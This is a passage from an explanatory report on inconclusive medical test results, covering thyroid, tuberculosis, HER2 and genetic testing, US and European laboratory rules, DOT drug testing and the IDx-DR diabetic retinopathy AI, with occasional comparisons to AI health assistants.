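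The second list leaves out a repeat biopsy because another needle sample could not distinguish a benign follicular growth from a follicular cancer. The two are made of similar cells, and *Molecular Testing in Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules* explains that a pathologist tells them apart by whether the growth has invaded its capsule or a blood vessel. A needle collects loose cells, which cannot show this invasion.

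A repeat biopsy often helps when the first shows atypia. *Comparison of Cytological, Histopathological, and Imaging Findings Based on 10 mm Threshold* cites a 2019 series in which 72% of such nodules moved to another category on repeat biopsy, 17% to suspicious or malignant. Chen, Fu and He (2026) found that the interval between the two biopsies did not affect their diagnostic performance.

These figures help show whether an undetermined thyroid biopsy is indeterminate in the strict sense, a question raised in the definitions. Fewer than 10% of thyroid nodules are malignant, according to Moorthy (2026), in *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules*. If the probability of cancer is 10% before the biopsy and 22% after a finding of atypia, the likelihood ratio is about 2.5, which makes the result intermediate. The true ratio may be lower, because doctors choose which nodules to biopsy, so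 the pre-test probability is probably above 10%, and because the published cancer risks come largely from patients who had surgery, who tend to be the most worrying cases. In *Integrating TBSRTC subcategorization and BRAF V600E testing for precision management*, 62% of the patients who had surgery after a finding of atypia had cancer. Cancer risk also varies within the atypia category. *Thyroid Nodules with Nuclear Atypia of Undetermined Significance* reports that the risk is twice as high when the abnormality is in the cell nuclei as when it is elsewhere.

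### Blood tests for tuberculosis

Many people carry tuberculosis bacteria without being ill. To identify these people, a laboratory mixes a blood sample with proteins from the bacterium and measures interferon-gamma, a signalling substance that immune cells release if they recognise the proteins. QuantiFERON, the most widely used version of this test, has two controls. One tube contains no stimulant and is used to measure the background level of interferon-gamma, while another contains a substance that should make any healthy immune cells respond.

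Under the manufacturer's rules, as given in *Optimizing diagnosis of Mycobacterium tuberculosis latent infection* (Amen, Dumestre-Pérard and colleagues, 2026), the result is indeterminate if the background exceeds 8 international units per millilitre, or if the positive control is below 0.5 and the blood has not reacted to the tuberculosis proteins. As with the Pap test, a weak sample can still produce a positive result but not a negative one.

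How often QuantiFERON tests give indeterminate results depends on the patients and on how staff handle the blood. Bi, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective Performance Analyses of over Two Million U.S. QuantiFERON Blood Sample Results*, found that 1.4% of 2.3 million tests were indeterminate. The rate was 0.83% when the laboratory received a single tube of blood and divided it up, and 4.2% when staff at the collection site filled all four test tubes. It was also higher in children under three (3.4%) and people over 65 (3.0%) than in other adults (1.2%). Amen and colleagues found that 6% of 6,600 tests at a hospital in Grenoble were indeterminate. *Factors associated with indeterminate QuantiFERON-TB Gold Plus Test results* reports a rate of 10% among 4,557 tests in a hospital series during the COVID-19 pandemic.

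Most indeterminate results come from a weak positive control, and the remedy is to test a new blood sample. Bi and colleagues had results from 416 repeat tests done within 30 days of an indeterminate result. Half were negative, 14% were positive and 36% were indeterminate again. A patient whose control fails repeatedly may have an immune system that does not respond, in which case testing another sample will not help.

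A high background seems to mean something quite different. In Grenoble it occurred in 57 patients. Of the 34 who gave a second sample, none tested negative. Thirty-one were positive on QuantiFERON or the rival test T-SPOT.TB. The other three had another indeterminate QuantiFERON result, and all three had confirmed or strongly suspected tuberculosis. Amen and colleagues mention that people with tuberculosis may already have raised interferon-gamma in their blood, which could explain the high background. The group is small, and 28 of the 34 came from countries where tuberculosis is common, so the proportion testing positive would probably be lower elsewhere. Still, a doctor who sees only "indeterminate" would not know that one cause is far more worrying than the other.

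T-SPOT.TB distinguishes invalid tests from borderline results. The laboratory counts responding immune cells, which appear as spots. Under the US *T-SPOT.TB Package Insert*, a result is positive at eight or more spots above background and borderline at five to seven, and the test is invalid if the negative control has more than ten spots. Quest Diagnostics, a large US laboratory company, advises retesting after a borderline result, notes that no guideline sets the interval, and suggests other tests if the second result is also borderline. A borderline result is still informative, because tuberculosis later develops several times as often after one as after a negative result. The Grenoble laboratory had no borderline category and set its cut-off at six, so a patient with seven spots in both parts of the test would be positive there and borderline in the United States.

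### HER2 in breast cancer

Some breast cancers have too much of a protein called HER2, and drugs such as trastuzumab work against them. A pathologist stains the tumour for the protein and scores it from 0 to 3+. The American Society of Clinical Oncology and the College of American Pathologists class 2+ as equivocal in their joint guideline, which they reaffirmed in 2023. A score of 2+ means that more than 10% of tumour cells have weak to moderate staining around their whole edge. Roughly a fifth of tumours score 2+, though the share varies widely between laboratories.

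The laboratory then usually takes another slice of the same tissue and counts copies of the HER2 gene using in situ hybridisation. A second stain would probably look much like the first, whereas the gene count measures the usual cause of the excess protein. In most 2+ tumours the gene is not amplified, and the laboratory reports them as HER2-negative.

Gene counts can also be ambiguous, and the second test used to have its own equivocal category. A second equivocal result had not helped oncologists decide whether to give the drug, and the 2018 version of the guideline removed the category. When the count falls in the middle range, the pathologist now compares it with the stain, a second observer recounts if necessary, and the laboratory reports positive or negative with a comment.

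The original score gained a new use in 2022, when US regulators approved trastuzumab deruxtecan for advanced breast cancers that score 1+, or 2+ without gene amplification. A patient with an equivocal stain and a negative gene test can therefore qualify for the drug. If the laboratory reported only the final "negative", her oncologist would not know that she qualified.

### Gene variants that nobody can interpret yet

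A genetic test may find a change in a gene (a variant) whose effect on health is unknown. In 2015, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology set out five classes of variant: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certain, so the uncertain class covers nearly everything between a 10% and a 90% chance that the variant causes disease. Uncertain variants are very common when a test covers many genes. In figures the testing company Invitae published in 2023, 41% of about 1.7 million people had at least one.

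Under the 2015 standards, doctors should not base treatment on such a variant. They go by the patient's own and family history instead. Repeating the test would not help, since it would only find the same variant again. The missing evidence about the variant has to come from other people, such as relatives who carry it, whether or not they have fallen ill.

The evidence needed to resolve an uncertain genetic variant can take years to arrive. Mersch and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Variant Reclassification Following Hereditary Cancer Genetic Testing*, studied 1.45 million people tested by one US laboratory between 2006 and 2016. The laboratory reclassified 2,048 of 26,670 distinct uncertain variants (7.7%). About 91% of those became benign or likely benign, with a median time to an amended report of 1.2 years. The other 9% became pathogenic or likely pathogenic, with a median of 1.9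 years. Because many people shared the same variants, the changes affected a quarter of all the uncertain findings reported to patients. Somebody then has to find each patient and explain the change, and disputes over uncertain variants have reached the courts.

### Matching the next step to the cause

The table shows what a laboratory or doctor does first in each case, and what comes next if that does not settle the question.

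| Category | Cause | First step | If that does not settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory Pap test | Too few readable cells | New sample within four months | Colposcopy |
| ASC-US | Slightly abnormal cells | Reflex HPV test | Colposcopy or a timed recheck, depending on risk |
| Nondiagnostic thyroid biopsy | Too few readable cells | New biopsy with ultrasound | Close observation or surgery |
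| Thyroid atypia | Abnormal cells, cause unclear | New biopsy or molecular test | Observation or surgery |
| Indeterminate QuantiFERON | A control failed | New blood sample | A different test |
| Borderline T-SPOT.TB | Count close to the cut-off | New blood sample | A different test |
| HER2 score of 2+ | Staining between negative and positive | Gene count on the same tissue | Recount by a second observer |
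| Uncertain gene variant | Too little evidence about the variant | No treatment based on it | Reclassification when evidence arrives |

When a sample is bad, laboratories ask for a new one. When the sample is readable but the result is ambiguous, they usually follow up with a different kind of measurement. Borderline T-SPOT.TB results are an exception. The laboratory asks for more blood even though the sample was good, which makes some sense because counts near a cut-off are unstable.

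ASCCP also allows only one repeat after an unsatisfactory smear before a doctor has to look at the cervix directly. Without this limit, a woman whose anatomy or age makes it hard to get a good sample could have one failed test after another while a cancer grew.

Only some categories come with a risk figure. The thyroid system gives one even for failed samples, and ASCCP calculates risks from combinations of results and history. The usual QuantiFERON report does not estimate the patient's risk after a failed control, and the uncertain class for gene variants is too broad for a single figure to mean much.

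### How often the next step does not happen

A result category with a clear next step helps little if the patient never takes that step. At NYU Langone, only 45% of the women with an unsatisfactory Pap test had another Pap test or a biopsy within four months, and 57% had one at any time in the records. (The abstract also gives a total of 81%, which cannot be right, because 418 of the 1,496 women had an HPV result and no follow-up.) Some of the women with no recorded follow-up may have gone to a different clinic. Women who tested positive for HPV, and so were at higher risk, were more likely to return than those who tested negative (81% versus 57%), but about one in five of the HPV-positive women still had no recorded follow-up.

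Many patients in the tuberculosis studies were also lost to follow-up. In Grenoble, 23 of the 57 patients with a high background (40%) never gave a second sample, even though the result suggested infection in those who did. Bi and colleagues recorded about 29,600 indeterminate results from the current version of QuantiFERON, but only 793 second results after them (under 3%). Their data cover 14 months at one laboratory company, so they miss anyone who went elsewhere, had a different test or came back later. The true follow-up rate must be higher, but these data cannot show by how much.

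Some patients also get the right examination late. *Factors Associated With Timely Receipt of Colposcopy After Abnormal Cervical Cancer Screening* examined records of US patients, 80% of whom had public insurance. Patients completed colposcopy after 85.2% of the Pap tests that warranted it, but within the recommended time after only 59.8%. The timely share was only slightly higher in 2021 (63.3%) than in 2016 (59.6%). These figures include both clearly abnormal and inconclusive results, and follow-up may well be worse after inconclusive results alone.

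Declining to give a result does more harm when some patients never have the further examination. In the earlier example, a missed case counts as 100 units of harm, a false alarm as 5 and a decline as 1, and a patient whose scan was inconclusive has a 9% chance of bladder cancer. If everyone has the further examination, declining causes 1 unit of harm per patient. If 40% never have it, as in Grenoble, the average is 0.6 × 1 for those who do plus 0.4 × 0.09 × 100 for those who don't, or 4.2. Reporting every inconclusive scan as cancer would cause an average of 0.91 × 5, or about 4.6. If 45% never had the examination, declining would be slightly worse than that. The calculation assumes that everyone who hears "cancer" acts on it and that nobody who misses the examination is diagnosed in time some other way, so it somewhat overstates the harm of declining compared with reporting cancer.

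Reflex testing avoids part of this loss because the second test doesn't depend on the patient or the doctor remembering anything. The wording of the report also affects follow-up. Doctors are far more likely to order a colposcopy after an atypical smear if the pathologist recommends one than if the pathologist recommends a repeat smear.

### The case against undetermined categories

An undetermined category makes it easy for a pathologist to avoid a hard decision. The recommended limit for the thyroid atypia category is 10% of biopsies, but *Integrating TBSRTC subcategorization and BRAF V600E testing for precision management* cites centres that used it for 19% to 31%. *Thyroid cytology Bethesda category III (AUS/FLUS)* calls the category a broad "risk container" and notes that small differences in slide preparation or interpretation can put a sample in it.

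Such variation makes the published risk figures less reliable. If one laboratory puts many ordinary benign nodules in the category and another reserves it for worrying ones, the cancer rate in that category will be much lower at the first, and the published average of 22% will mislead doctors at both. The European guideline therefore recommends that each centre calculate its own risks.

Cytologists have the same difficulty with smears. *HPV-DNA testing for cervical cancer precursors*, a 2012 review, describes ASC-US as hard to reproduce even among experts, so a second expert may well disagree about the same slide. Goyal and Nguyen surveyed laboratories about unsatisfactory Pap tests because there were no standard guidelines for reviewing and handling them.

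Another objection is that these categories lead to treatment that patients don't need. Many people with undetermined thyroid nodules have had surgery just to find out what the nodule was. If the cancer risk is 30%, seven in ten operations for a follicular neoplasm would remove half of someone's thyroid for a benign growth. Molecular tests can spare some patients surgery, but *Molecular Testing in Thyroid Nodules* warns that the tests may be overused too. Many clinics set aside part of the first sample and send it for molecular testing if the biopsy is undetermined, which can add cost and delay treatment. The tests miss about 10% of cancers, so a negative result does not rule cancer out.

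Doctors sometimes act on an uncertain gene variant as if it were dangerous. Kurian and colleagues (2017), in *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making for Early-Stage Breast Cancer*, surveyed breast surgeons about uncertain variants in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes. Between a quarter and a half, depending on how many patients they treated, said they managed women with these variants the same way as women with a pathogenic variant. Mersch and colleagues' figures suggest that most such variants will prove harmless if they are ever reclassified. Patients can also worry for years about a finding that never required action.

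But abolishing the category would not remove the uncertainty. QuantiFERON has no official borderline band, and a reading of 0.35 or more above background counts as positive. Bi and colleagues found that 30% of patients retested within 30 days of a positive result were then negative. About 60% became negative when only one of the two tuberculosis tubes was positive and its reading was below 1.0, compared with only 4.4% when both tubes read 1.0 or more. All of these patients' first results were reported as "positive", and some patients may have taken months of preventive drugs because of a reading that a second sample would have reversed.

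Laboratories can instead keep the category and monitor how often they use it. The College of American Pathologists requires the laboratories it accredits to compile yearly statistics on Pap tests, including the number in each category and the cases where the smear and the later biopsy disagreed. Henry and Roberson (2023) published national figures for comparison. Nine in ten laboratories reported ASC-US in at most 11.7% of samples. For the same type of preparation, the median laboratory reported two atypical results for every definite lesion. A laboratory with a much higher ratio may be avoiding decisions, and one with a much lower ratio may be reporting lesions too readily.

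The ratio also depends on who the patients are. A laboratory that examines mainly smears from women with a positive HPV test will find more true lesions, so its ratio will fall even if its standards stay the same. Henry and Roberson therefore left out two laboratories that received more than a quarter of their slides from such women.

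## What must a laboratory do when it cannot give an answer?

Medical societies wrote most of the follow-up routines described so far, and their guidelines are advice. Federal rules bind US laboratories but cover less. Most of these rules come from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which apply to facilities that test material from the human body to diagnose, prevent or treat disease. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces CLIA and can suspend or revoke a laboratory's certificate. CLIA does not apply to a chat assistant that reads a photo or a description, because the assistant does not test material from the body.

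The simplest tests are exempt from most of the CLIA regulations. eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, the online text of those regulations, lists urine dipsticks, pregnancy tests and home blood glucose meters among these tests. A laboratory that runs them mainly has to follow the manufacturer's instructions. The duties below apply to more complex tests.

### Before the laboratory reports a result

A laboratory must write down in advance what makes a specimen unacceptable. Under eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, the part of the regulations on testing, its procedure manual must also explain how to recognise a badly prepared slide, list each test's limitations and say what to do if the equipment stops working. The laboratory director has to approve these procedures, so a technician who receives a clotted sample at night applies a rule the director has already approved. The regulations let each laboratory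 set its own criteria, so two laboratories may treat the same specimen differently.

A laboratory's test request form must ask the doctor for any further information the test needs. For a Pap smear, this includes the date of the woman's last period and whether she has had an abnormal report, treatment or biopsy before. This is the nearest legal counterpart to a follow-up question from an AI assistant, but the laboratory only has to ask, and no rule requires it to withhold the result if the doctor leaves the box empty.

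The laboratory also has to check that the test is working by running controls, which are samples whose correct result it already knows. On each day of testing, it must normally run two controls of different concentrations for a test that gives a number, or a positive and a negative control for a test that gives a yes or no. Some tests copy genetic material, and substances in the sample can block the copying. If this is a significant cause of false negatives, the laboratory needs a control that can detect it.

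The laboratory may not report any patient's result until the daily controls come out within its limits. The controls in a QuantiFERON test, however, use the patient's own blood, so a failure affects only that patient.

A failed control can also cast doubt on results that have already gone out. The laboratory must review every patient result since the controls last passed and work out whether the fault affected it. If the controls passed on Monday morning and failed on Tuesday morning, Monday's patients may have received wrong results. An AI developer could run a similar daily check by giving its assistant questions with known answers, but passing would be weaker evidence that the next answer is right. A chemical reaction that works on two control samples will probably work on the next blood sample, whereas a correct answer about one skin mole is weak evidence that the assistant will be right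 about the next.

### What the report must contain

CLIA gives the laboratory a few specific duties when something goes wrong with a specimen or a result.

| Situation | What the laboratory must do | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|
| The specimen fails the acceptance criteria | State its condition and what the laboratory did with it | Whoever receives the report |
| A result indicates an immediate threat to life | Raise the alarm immediately | The person or organisation that requested the test and, if applicable, the person responsible for using the result |
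| The result will be late | Decide, from the urgency of the test, whether to give notice | The "appropriate individual(s)" |
| The laboratory finds an error in a report | Give prompt notice, issue a corrected report and keep both versions | The person who ordered the test and, if applicable, the person using the result |

These duties may not fully cover an inconclusive result. Suppose a laboratory rejects a blood sample because its red cells have burst and released potassium, which would make the measured level falsely high. The report must mention the burst cells. The patient may still have a dangerous potassium level, but the laboratory has no duty to raise the alarm because it has no result that indicates danger. It only has to consider whether the delay is serious enough for a phone call.

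The regulations also require less explanation than a doctor might want. After an indeterminate QuantiFERON result, a doctor would want to know which control failed, since a high background is more worrying than a weak positive control. CLIA's list of required report contents does not include which control failed, a probability of disease, or a recommended next step. The laboratory must supply information that affects the interpretation of a result, such as known interferences, but only if a client asks for it.

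Some states go further. A proposed revision of the New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2025) would require laboratories that test a compromised specimen to state in their report what the problem was and any effect it has on the interpretation of the result. A doctor who reads that a sample arrived late may not know whether the delay matters for that test, and under the proposed rule the laboratory would have to tell them.

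### Stricter rules for cervical smears

The CLIA rules are most detailed for cytology. A laboratory must report an unsatisfactory slide as unsatisfactory, and can't report only that it found no abnormal cells.

A technical supervisor must confirm every smear that a screener classes as ASC-US, the undetermined category, and every smear with a definite abnormality. A second person must check at least 10% of the smears that screeners call negative, including some from women at higher risk, before the laboratory reports them. Neither requirement covers unsatisfactory smears, so the federal rules allow one screener to put a smear in that category without anyone else looking at it.

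The rules require each laboratory to compile yearly statistics that include the number of cases in each diagnostic category and the number that were unsatisfactory. The laboratory must also compare each screener's reviewed cases with its overall figures and record the reasons for any discrepancy. Federal rules don't limit the share of smears that a laboratory may call unsatisfactory or ASC-US, so a high count doesn't break a rule, though it may lead the laboratory or an inspector to ask questions. CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix C* (2024) updated the guidance for inspectors and lists the yearly cytology statistics and test reports among the topics it clarified.

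Another rule limits a screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. This matters for inconclusive results because a hurried screener can miss abnormal cells or give up too soon on a difficult slide.

### How manufacturers should count inconclusive results

A company that wants to sell a diagnostic device in the United States, including one that uses AI, may have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how accurate the device is. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains how to present the evidence for tests meant to give a yes-or-no answer. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends a full account of how many people the researchers planned to test, how many they tested, and how many they included in or left out of the final analysis.

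The guidance also recommends that researchers list ambiguous results separately for people with and without the disease. Readers need these figures to calculate a likelihood ratio for the middle row, as in the bladder cancer study.

The FDA warns that discarding equivocal results will probably bias the accuracy figures. It suggests, as one option, calculating accuracy twice, once counting the equivocal results as positive and once counting them as negative. The table shows both calculations for the bladder scans.

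| Treatment of the 111 inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as positive | 95% | 83% |
| Count them as negative | 88% | 99.8% |
| Drop them | 94% | 99.8% |

Dropping the inconclusive scans gives almost the best figure in both columns. No way of counting them as positive or negative can match both figures unless the radiologist already knows who has cancer, because counting more scans as positive to catch cancers also adds false alarms. The double calculation shows this trade-off. FDA adds that this method may not suit every test and advises companies to consult its statisticians.

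Researchers can also keep inconclusive results out of a study by choosing patients who are easy to classify. If they recruit only very healthy people and people with severe disease, few results will fall in the middle, and the test will look better than it is in ordinary use. FDA therefore recommends including people across the whole range of the disease and people with other conditions that might affect the test's results. An AI company that evaluates its assistant only on textbook cases would overstate the assistant's performance in the same way.

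FDA also objects to retesting only the people on whom two tests disagree. In its worked example, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. The researchers use a better test to settle the nine disagreements and correct the older test's result wherever it was wrong. Agreement then rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But nobody rechecked the 211 agreements, and both tests were wrong in seven of them. This kind of retesting can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so, as FDA notes, even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the figure. Developers would make the same error if they asked doctors to reconsider only the cases where an assistant disagreed with them.

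### Tests that laboratories develop themselves

Many laboratories design and run their own tests instead of buying kits. FDA long held that these tests were medical devices but mostly chose not to regulate them. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in regulation over four years. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule on 31 March 2025, holding that FDA had no authority to regulate these laboratory services as devices. FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulations that September.

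CLIA still applies to these tests. Before reporting results, the laboratory must establish the test's accuracy, precision, reportable range and normal values, along with its analytical sensitivity and specificity. Analytical sensitivity is about how small an amount of a substance the test can detect, not the share of sick people who test positive. The laboratory must also establish any other characteristic that the test's performance depends on, but the regulations don't specifically require it to establish how many patients will get no clear answer. A doctor may have no published figure for how often such a test is inconclusive unless the laboratory chooses to provide one.

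### International and European rules

ISO 15189:2022, the international quality standard for medical laboratories, is voluntary unless a government, insurer or hospital requires it. It allows for cases where rejecting a poor sample would be worse for the patient than testing it. Spinal fluid from a sick newborn, for instance, may be very hard to replace. If the laboratory accepts a compromised sample because it is critical or irreplaceable, the report must describe the problem and, if the problem could affect the results, advise caution in interpreting them. CLIA requires the laboratory to disclose the condition of the sample but does not mention advising caution.

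The ISO standard is also more specific than CLIA about urgent results. The laboratory must record whom it told, when, and any difficulty in reaching them, and it must have a procedure for staff to follow when they cannot reach the responsible person. CLIA requires the laboratory to alert someone but does not specify a fallback if nobody answers.

The European Union regulates the tests themselves through its In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation of 2017. Manufacturers must provide evidence of clinical performance, such as sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios. Hospitals may make their own tests if, among other conditions, the laboratory complies with ISO 15189, a general quality standard, or, where applicable, national rules. The United States similarly relies on CLIA to control in-house tests.

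The European rules for self-tests cover the situation closest to that of someone using an AI health assistant. The instructions must advise the person on what to do after a positive, negative or indeterminate result, in terms a layperson can easily understand. They must also explain the limits of the test and the possibility of a false result, and tell the user not to make medical decisions without consulting a professional. A manufacturer can't assume that a doctor will explain an indeterminate result, because the person may be alone when they get it. But printed instructions give everyone the same advice, whatever their symptoms, and nobody finds out whether they followed it.

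### Workplace drug testing

The strictest follow-up rules apply to people who are not patients. The US Department of Transportation requires drug tests for truck drivers and others whose work affects public safety. Laboratories federally certified for drug testing perform these tests, and CLIA exempts that work. Some people benefit when the laboratory cannot get a result from their sample, a problem that medical testing mostly lacks.

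A urine drug test result is invalid if the laboratory cannot establish a valid positive or negative and cannot show that the employee tampered with the sample. For example, something in the urine may have interfered with the test, or its acidity may be abnormal. The Department of Transportation's current rule for urine, *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.90* (section 40.96 until 2023), requires the laboratory to contact a medical review officer and discuss whether another certified laboratory might be able to get an answer. This officer is a physician who reviews the results independently. The laboratory must also report why the result was invalid and, where appropriate, the measurement behind that finding.

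If further testing would not help, the physician must contact the employee. The eCFR text of the review rules requires at least three attempts over 24 hours, using the daytime and evening phone numbers on the form. If these fail, the physician asks the employer to pass on a message but may not reveal the result. The process can continue without an interview if the employee refuses to talk, does not call within 72 hours of getting the employer's message, or cannot be reached within ten days. Otherwise the physician asks about medicines and illnesses, and the answer determines the next step.

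| What the physician learns | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| There is an acceptable medical explanation | Cancels the test and requires nothing more, unless the job depends on a negative result |
| There is no explanation, but the employee denies tampering | Cancels the test and orders an immediate new sample under direct observation |
| Heat and delay in transit explain a slightly high pH | Cancels the test and requires nothing more, unless the job depends on a negative result |
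| The employee admits tampering | Reports a refusal to take the test |
| The employee admits using a drug | Cancels the test and reports the admission to the employer |
| An observed second sample is invalid for the same reason | Cancels the test, and arranges a medical evaluation if the job depends on a negative result |
| An observed second sample is invalid for a different reason | Orders another observed sample without warning the employee |

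The employer may not treat an invalid result as evidence of guilt or as a pass. Under the employers' section of the rules in the eCFR, when an invalid result requires a second collection, the only action the employer may take is to have a new sample collected. An applicant who needs a negative result before starting work must provide another specimen, and while a result is outstanding, the employer must not assume it will be negative.

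The process also provides for people who can never give a valid sample, perhaps because of a long-term illness. If the job depends on a negative result, a physician examines the person for signs of drug use. If there are none, the reviewing physician reports the test as negative and notes the reason for the examination. If there are signs, the test remains cancelled and the person cannot do the job. Without this provision, someone whose medical condition makes every sample invalid could be tested repeatedly and never be allowed to work.

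Even such detailed rules can require a step that is not available. Since 2023 they have allowed saliva samples as an alternative to urine, and in some situations required them. But no laboratory had federal certification to test saliva as of 1 May 2026, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *DOT rule acknowledges delay on oral fluid drug testing*, which quotes the government calling the problem an "inadvertent factual impossibility". The Department of Transportation's *DOT publishes Final Rule to Amend the Oral Fluid Rule* (2026) explains that, since 10 June, employers must arrange an observed urine collection when a required saliva test is unavailable. An AI assistant creates the same problem when it refers users to a clinic with no appointments, and offering a second option would help there too.

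The drug-testing rules depend on the employer's power over the employee. An employer can order a truck driver to give another sample, but a laboratory cannot order a patient to have another biopsy, and an assistant cannot make anyone see a doctor. Few people would accept anything as intrusive as observed collection in ordinary medical care. Other parts of the process don't require such power. Someone could explain why a result is unusable, try several times to reach the person concerned, record the attempts and set a date for the next step.

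### Who has to check on the patient?

CLIA has no equivalent of the medical review officer. The laboratory must send alerts and corrections to the person who ordered the test and, if applicable, to whoever will use the result. It must also have a system for identifying and documenting breakdowns in communication with the people who order or receive results. But once an accurate report has reached the right doctor, the CLIA rules don't require the laboratory to find out whether the patient has heard about it or had another test.

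In many cases the laboratory could not easily contact the patient. Federal rules require the request form to identify the patient, give their sex and age or date of birth, and include the name and address of the person who ordered the test, but they do not require the patient's phone number or address. Patients can ask for a copy of a completed report, but this helps only if they know the report exists and can understand it.

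This division of work is defensible because the doctor knows why the test was necessary, what other examinations have shown and whether the patient has already gone elsewhere. A laboratory that called patients directly might alarm someone whose doctor had already resolved the matter, or give advice that contradicted the doctor's. But CLIA does not regulate the doctors who receive laboratory reports, so professional standards and the civil courts largely determine what a doctor owes a patient after an unclear result.

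Under the cytology rules, a laboratory that finds a high-grade lesion or cancer must review any normal or negative smears it still has from the previous five years and correct a report if the patient's current care depends on it. It must also compare such findings with any biopsy report it has on file. It only has to count unsatisfactory smears. Researchers found the low follow-up rate at NYU Langone by reviewing records, and another laboratory with the same rate could pass a CLIA inspection without anyone having calculated it.

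Applying these reporting duties to chat assistants would leave an even larger gap, because usually only the user sees the reply. If an assistant promptly and accurately told the woman with the changing mole that her photo was too blurred to assess, it would have done what CLIA requires of a laboratory with a bad specimen, but no one else would know that she still needed an answer.

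## What do regulated AI devices do when they cannot give an answer?

CLIA does not cover software that reads a photo, but medical device law can. Regulators have already licensed AI systems that give medical answers and sometimes withhold them. The best-documented ones screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices vision changes, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. With a camera and one of these systems, a family doctor's staff can check for the disease during an ordinary visit.

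### Three possible results

In April 2018, FDA authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnostic decision without a clinician also reading the image. An operator takes two photos of each retina, and the software returns one of three results: more than mild retinopathy detected, more than mild retinopathy not detected, or insufficient image quality.

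*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the two programs behind these results. One checks the focus, exposure and colour of the photos and whether they show the right part of the retina. The other looks for signs of disease and gives a result only if the photos pass the quality check. "Insufficient quality" is therefore an uninterpretable result, with a cause that the operator may be able to fix. IDx-DR applies a single cut-off and classifies every readable case as positive or negative, so it has no category for a sharp photo with borderline signs of disease.

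When photos fail, the software indicates whether the problem is the area they show or their quality, so the operator knows what to change. In the trial that led to the authorisation, the operator could try three times. If the photos still failed, the patient received eye drops to widen the pupils, and the operator tried up to three more times. The final result was "insufficient quality" only if those attempts also failed.

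According to FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, a patient without a result should "always be immediately retested or referred to an eye care provider". If eye drops did not help, the patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem such as a cataract, and should see an eye care provider. ASCCP's guideline on unsatisfactory smears works the same way.

FDA also set conditions that apply to later products of the same type. The manufacturer must provide training in how to take good photos and test whether the training works. It must also measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. The labelling must explain how to get good photos, warn about factors that spoil them, and summarise the device's performance for each output. IDx, which developed the system, also set a requirement in its own test plan. After four hours of training,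 operators with no experience of eye photography had to get four usable photos from at least 80% of the people who completed the procedure.

### How unreadable photos change the trial results

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 892 completed it. A specialist reading centre graded separate, more detailed images to establish who had the disease. It could not provide a complete grade for 40 people, and another 33 had no disease result from IDx-DR, which left 819 for full analysis. Of the 852 people with a complete grade, 819 (96.1%) also got a disease result from IDx-DR. This share, called imageability, is the same quantity as test yield or coverage.

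Many of those results took more than one attempt. About 65% of participants had usable photos the first time, and another 12% did after one or two retries. The remaining 24% needed the drops, and most of them had usable photos on the first attempt afterward.

IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%. This figure excludes the 33 people with unreadable photos, ten of whom had the disease. (FDA's summary gives the number of unreadable cases as 33 in one passage and 38 in another, but only 33 fits the reported imageability.) The table shows the results with these people included.

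| Treatment of the 33 unreadable cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Count them as positive | 88.0% | 86.3% |
| Count them as negative | 83.2% | 89.9% |

The software performs identically whatever people without a result do next, but their actions determine which row best describes the service. If they all go to an eye specialist, as the labelling advises, it is the second row. If they all go home and do nothing, it is the third, where sensitivity is below the 85% threshold the researchers had set for the trial.

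Abràmoff and colleagues also published a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%, which they calculated by assuming that IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40 people without a complete reference grade. This figure does not show what would happen if the people with unreadable photos were not examined further.

An unreadable result barely changed the estimate of a patient's risk. Of the 33 people who got one, 30% had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of everyone with a reference grade. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, and with only ten cases the true ratio could easily be 1. After a negative result, the risk was only 4%, so a patient who took "insufficient quality" as an all-clear would underestimate their risk about sevenfold.

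Results from a programme in which people read the photos give some support for this. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reviewed the later eye examinations of 799 American Indian and Alaska Native patients whose photos had been ungradable. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than in the programme as a whole. But the sample included only patients who had the examination within a year, and many of their records did not specify how severe the disease was.

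Repeating the photo works less well when the cause is in the patient. Of the 73 people Abràmoff and colleagues could not fully analyse, 48% had lenses that were cloudy or impossible to grade, compared with 10% of the others. In a smaller study for the FDA, 24 people went through the whole procedure ten times each. Five of the 240 sets of photos were unreadable, and all five came from one person.

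### Unreadable photos in ordinary clinics

Clinics outside the trial have had more trouble. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested a Google system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the retina specialists who checked the images detected 84.8%. But according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, it rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality. At the high end of that range, the system is of limited use to a clinic, however accurate it is.

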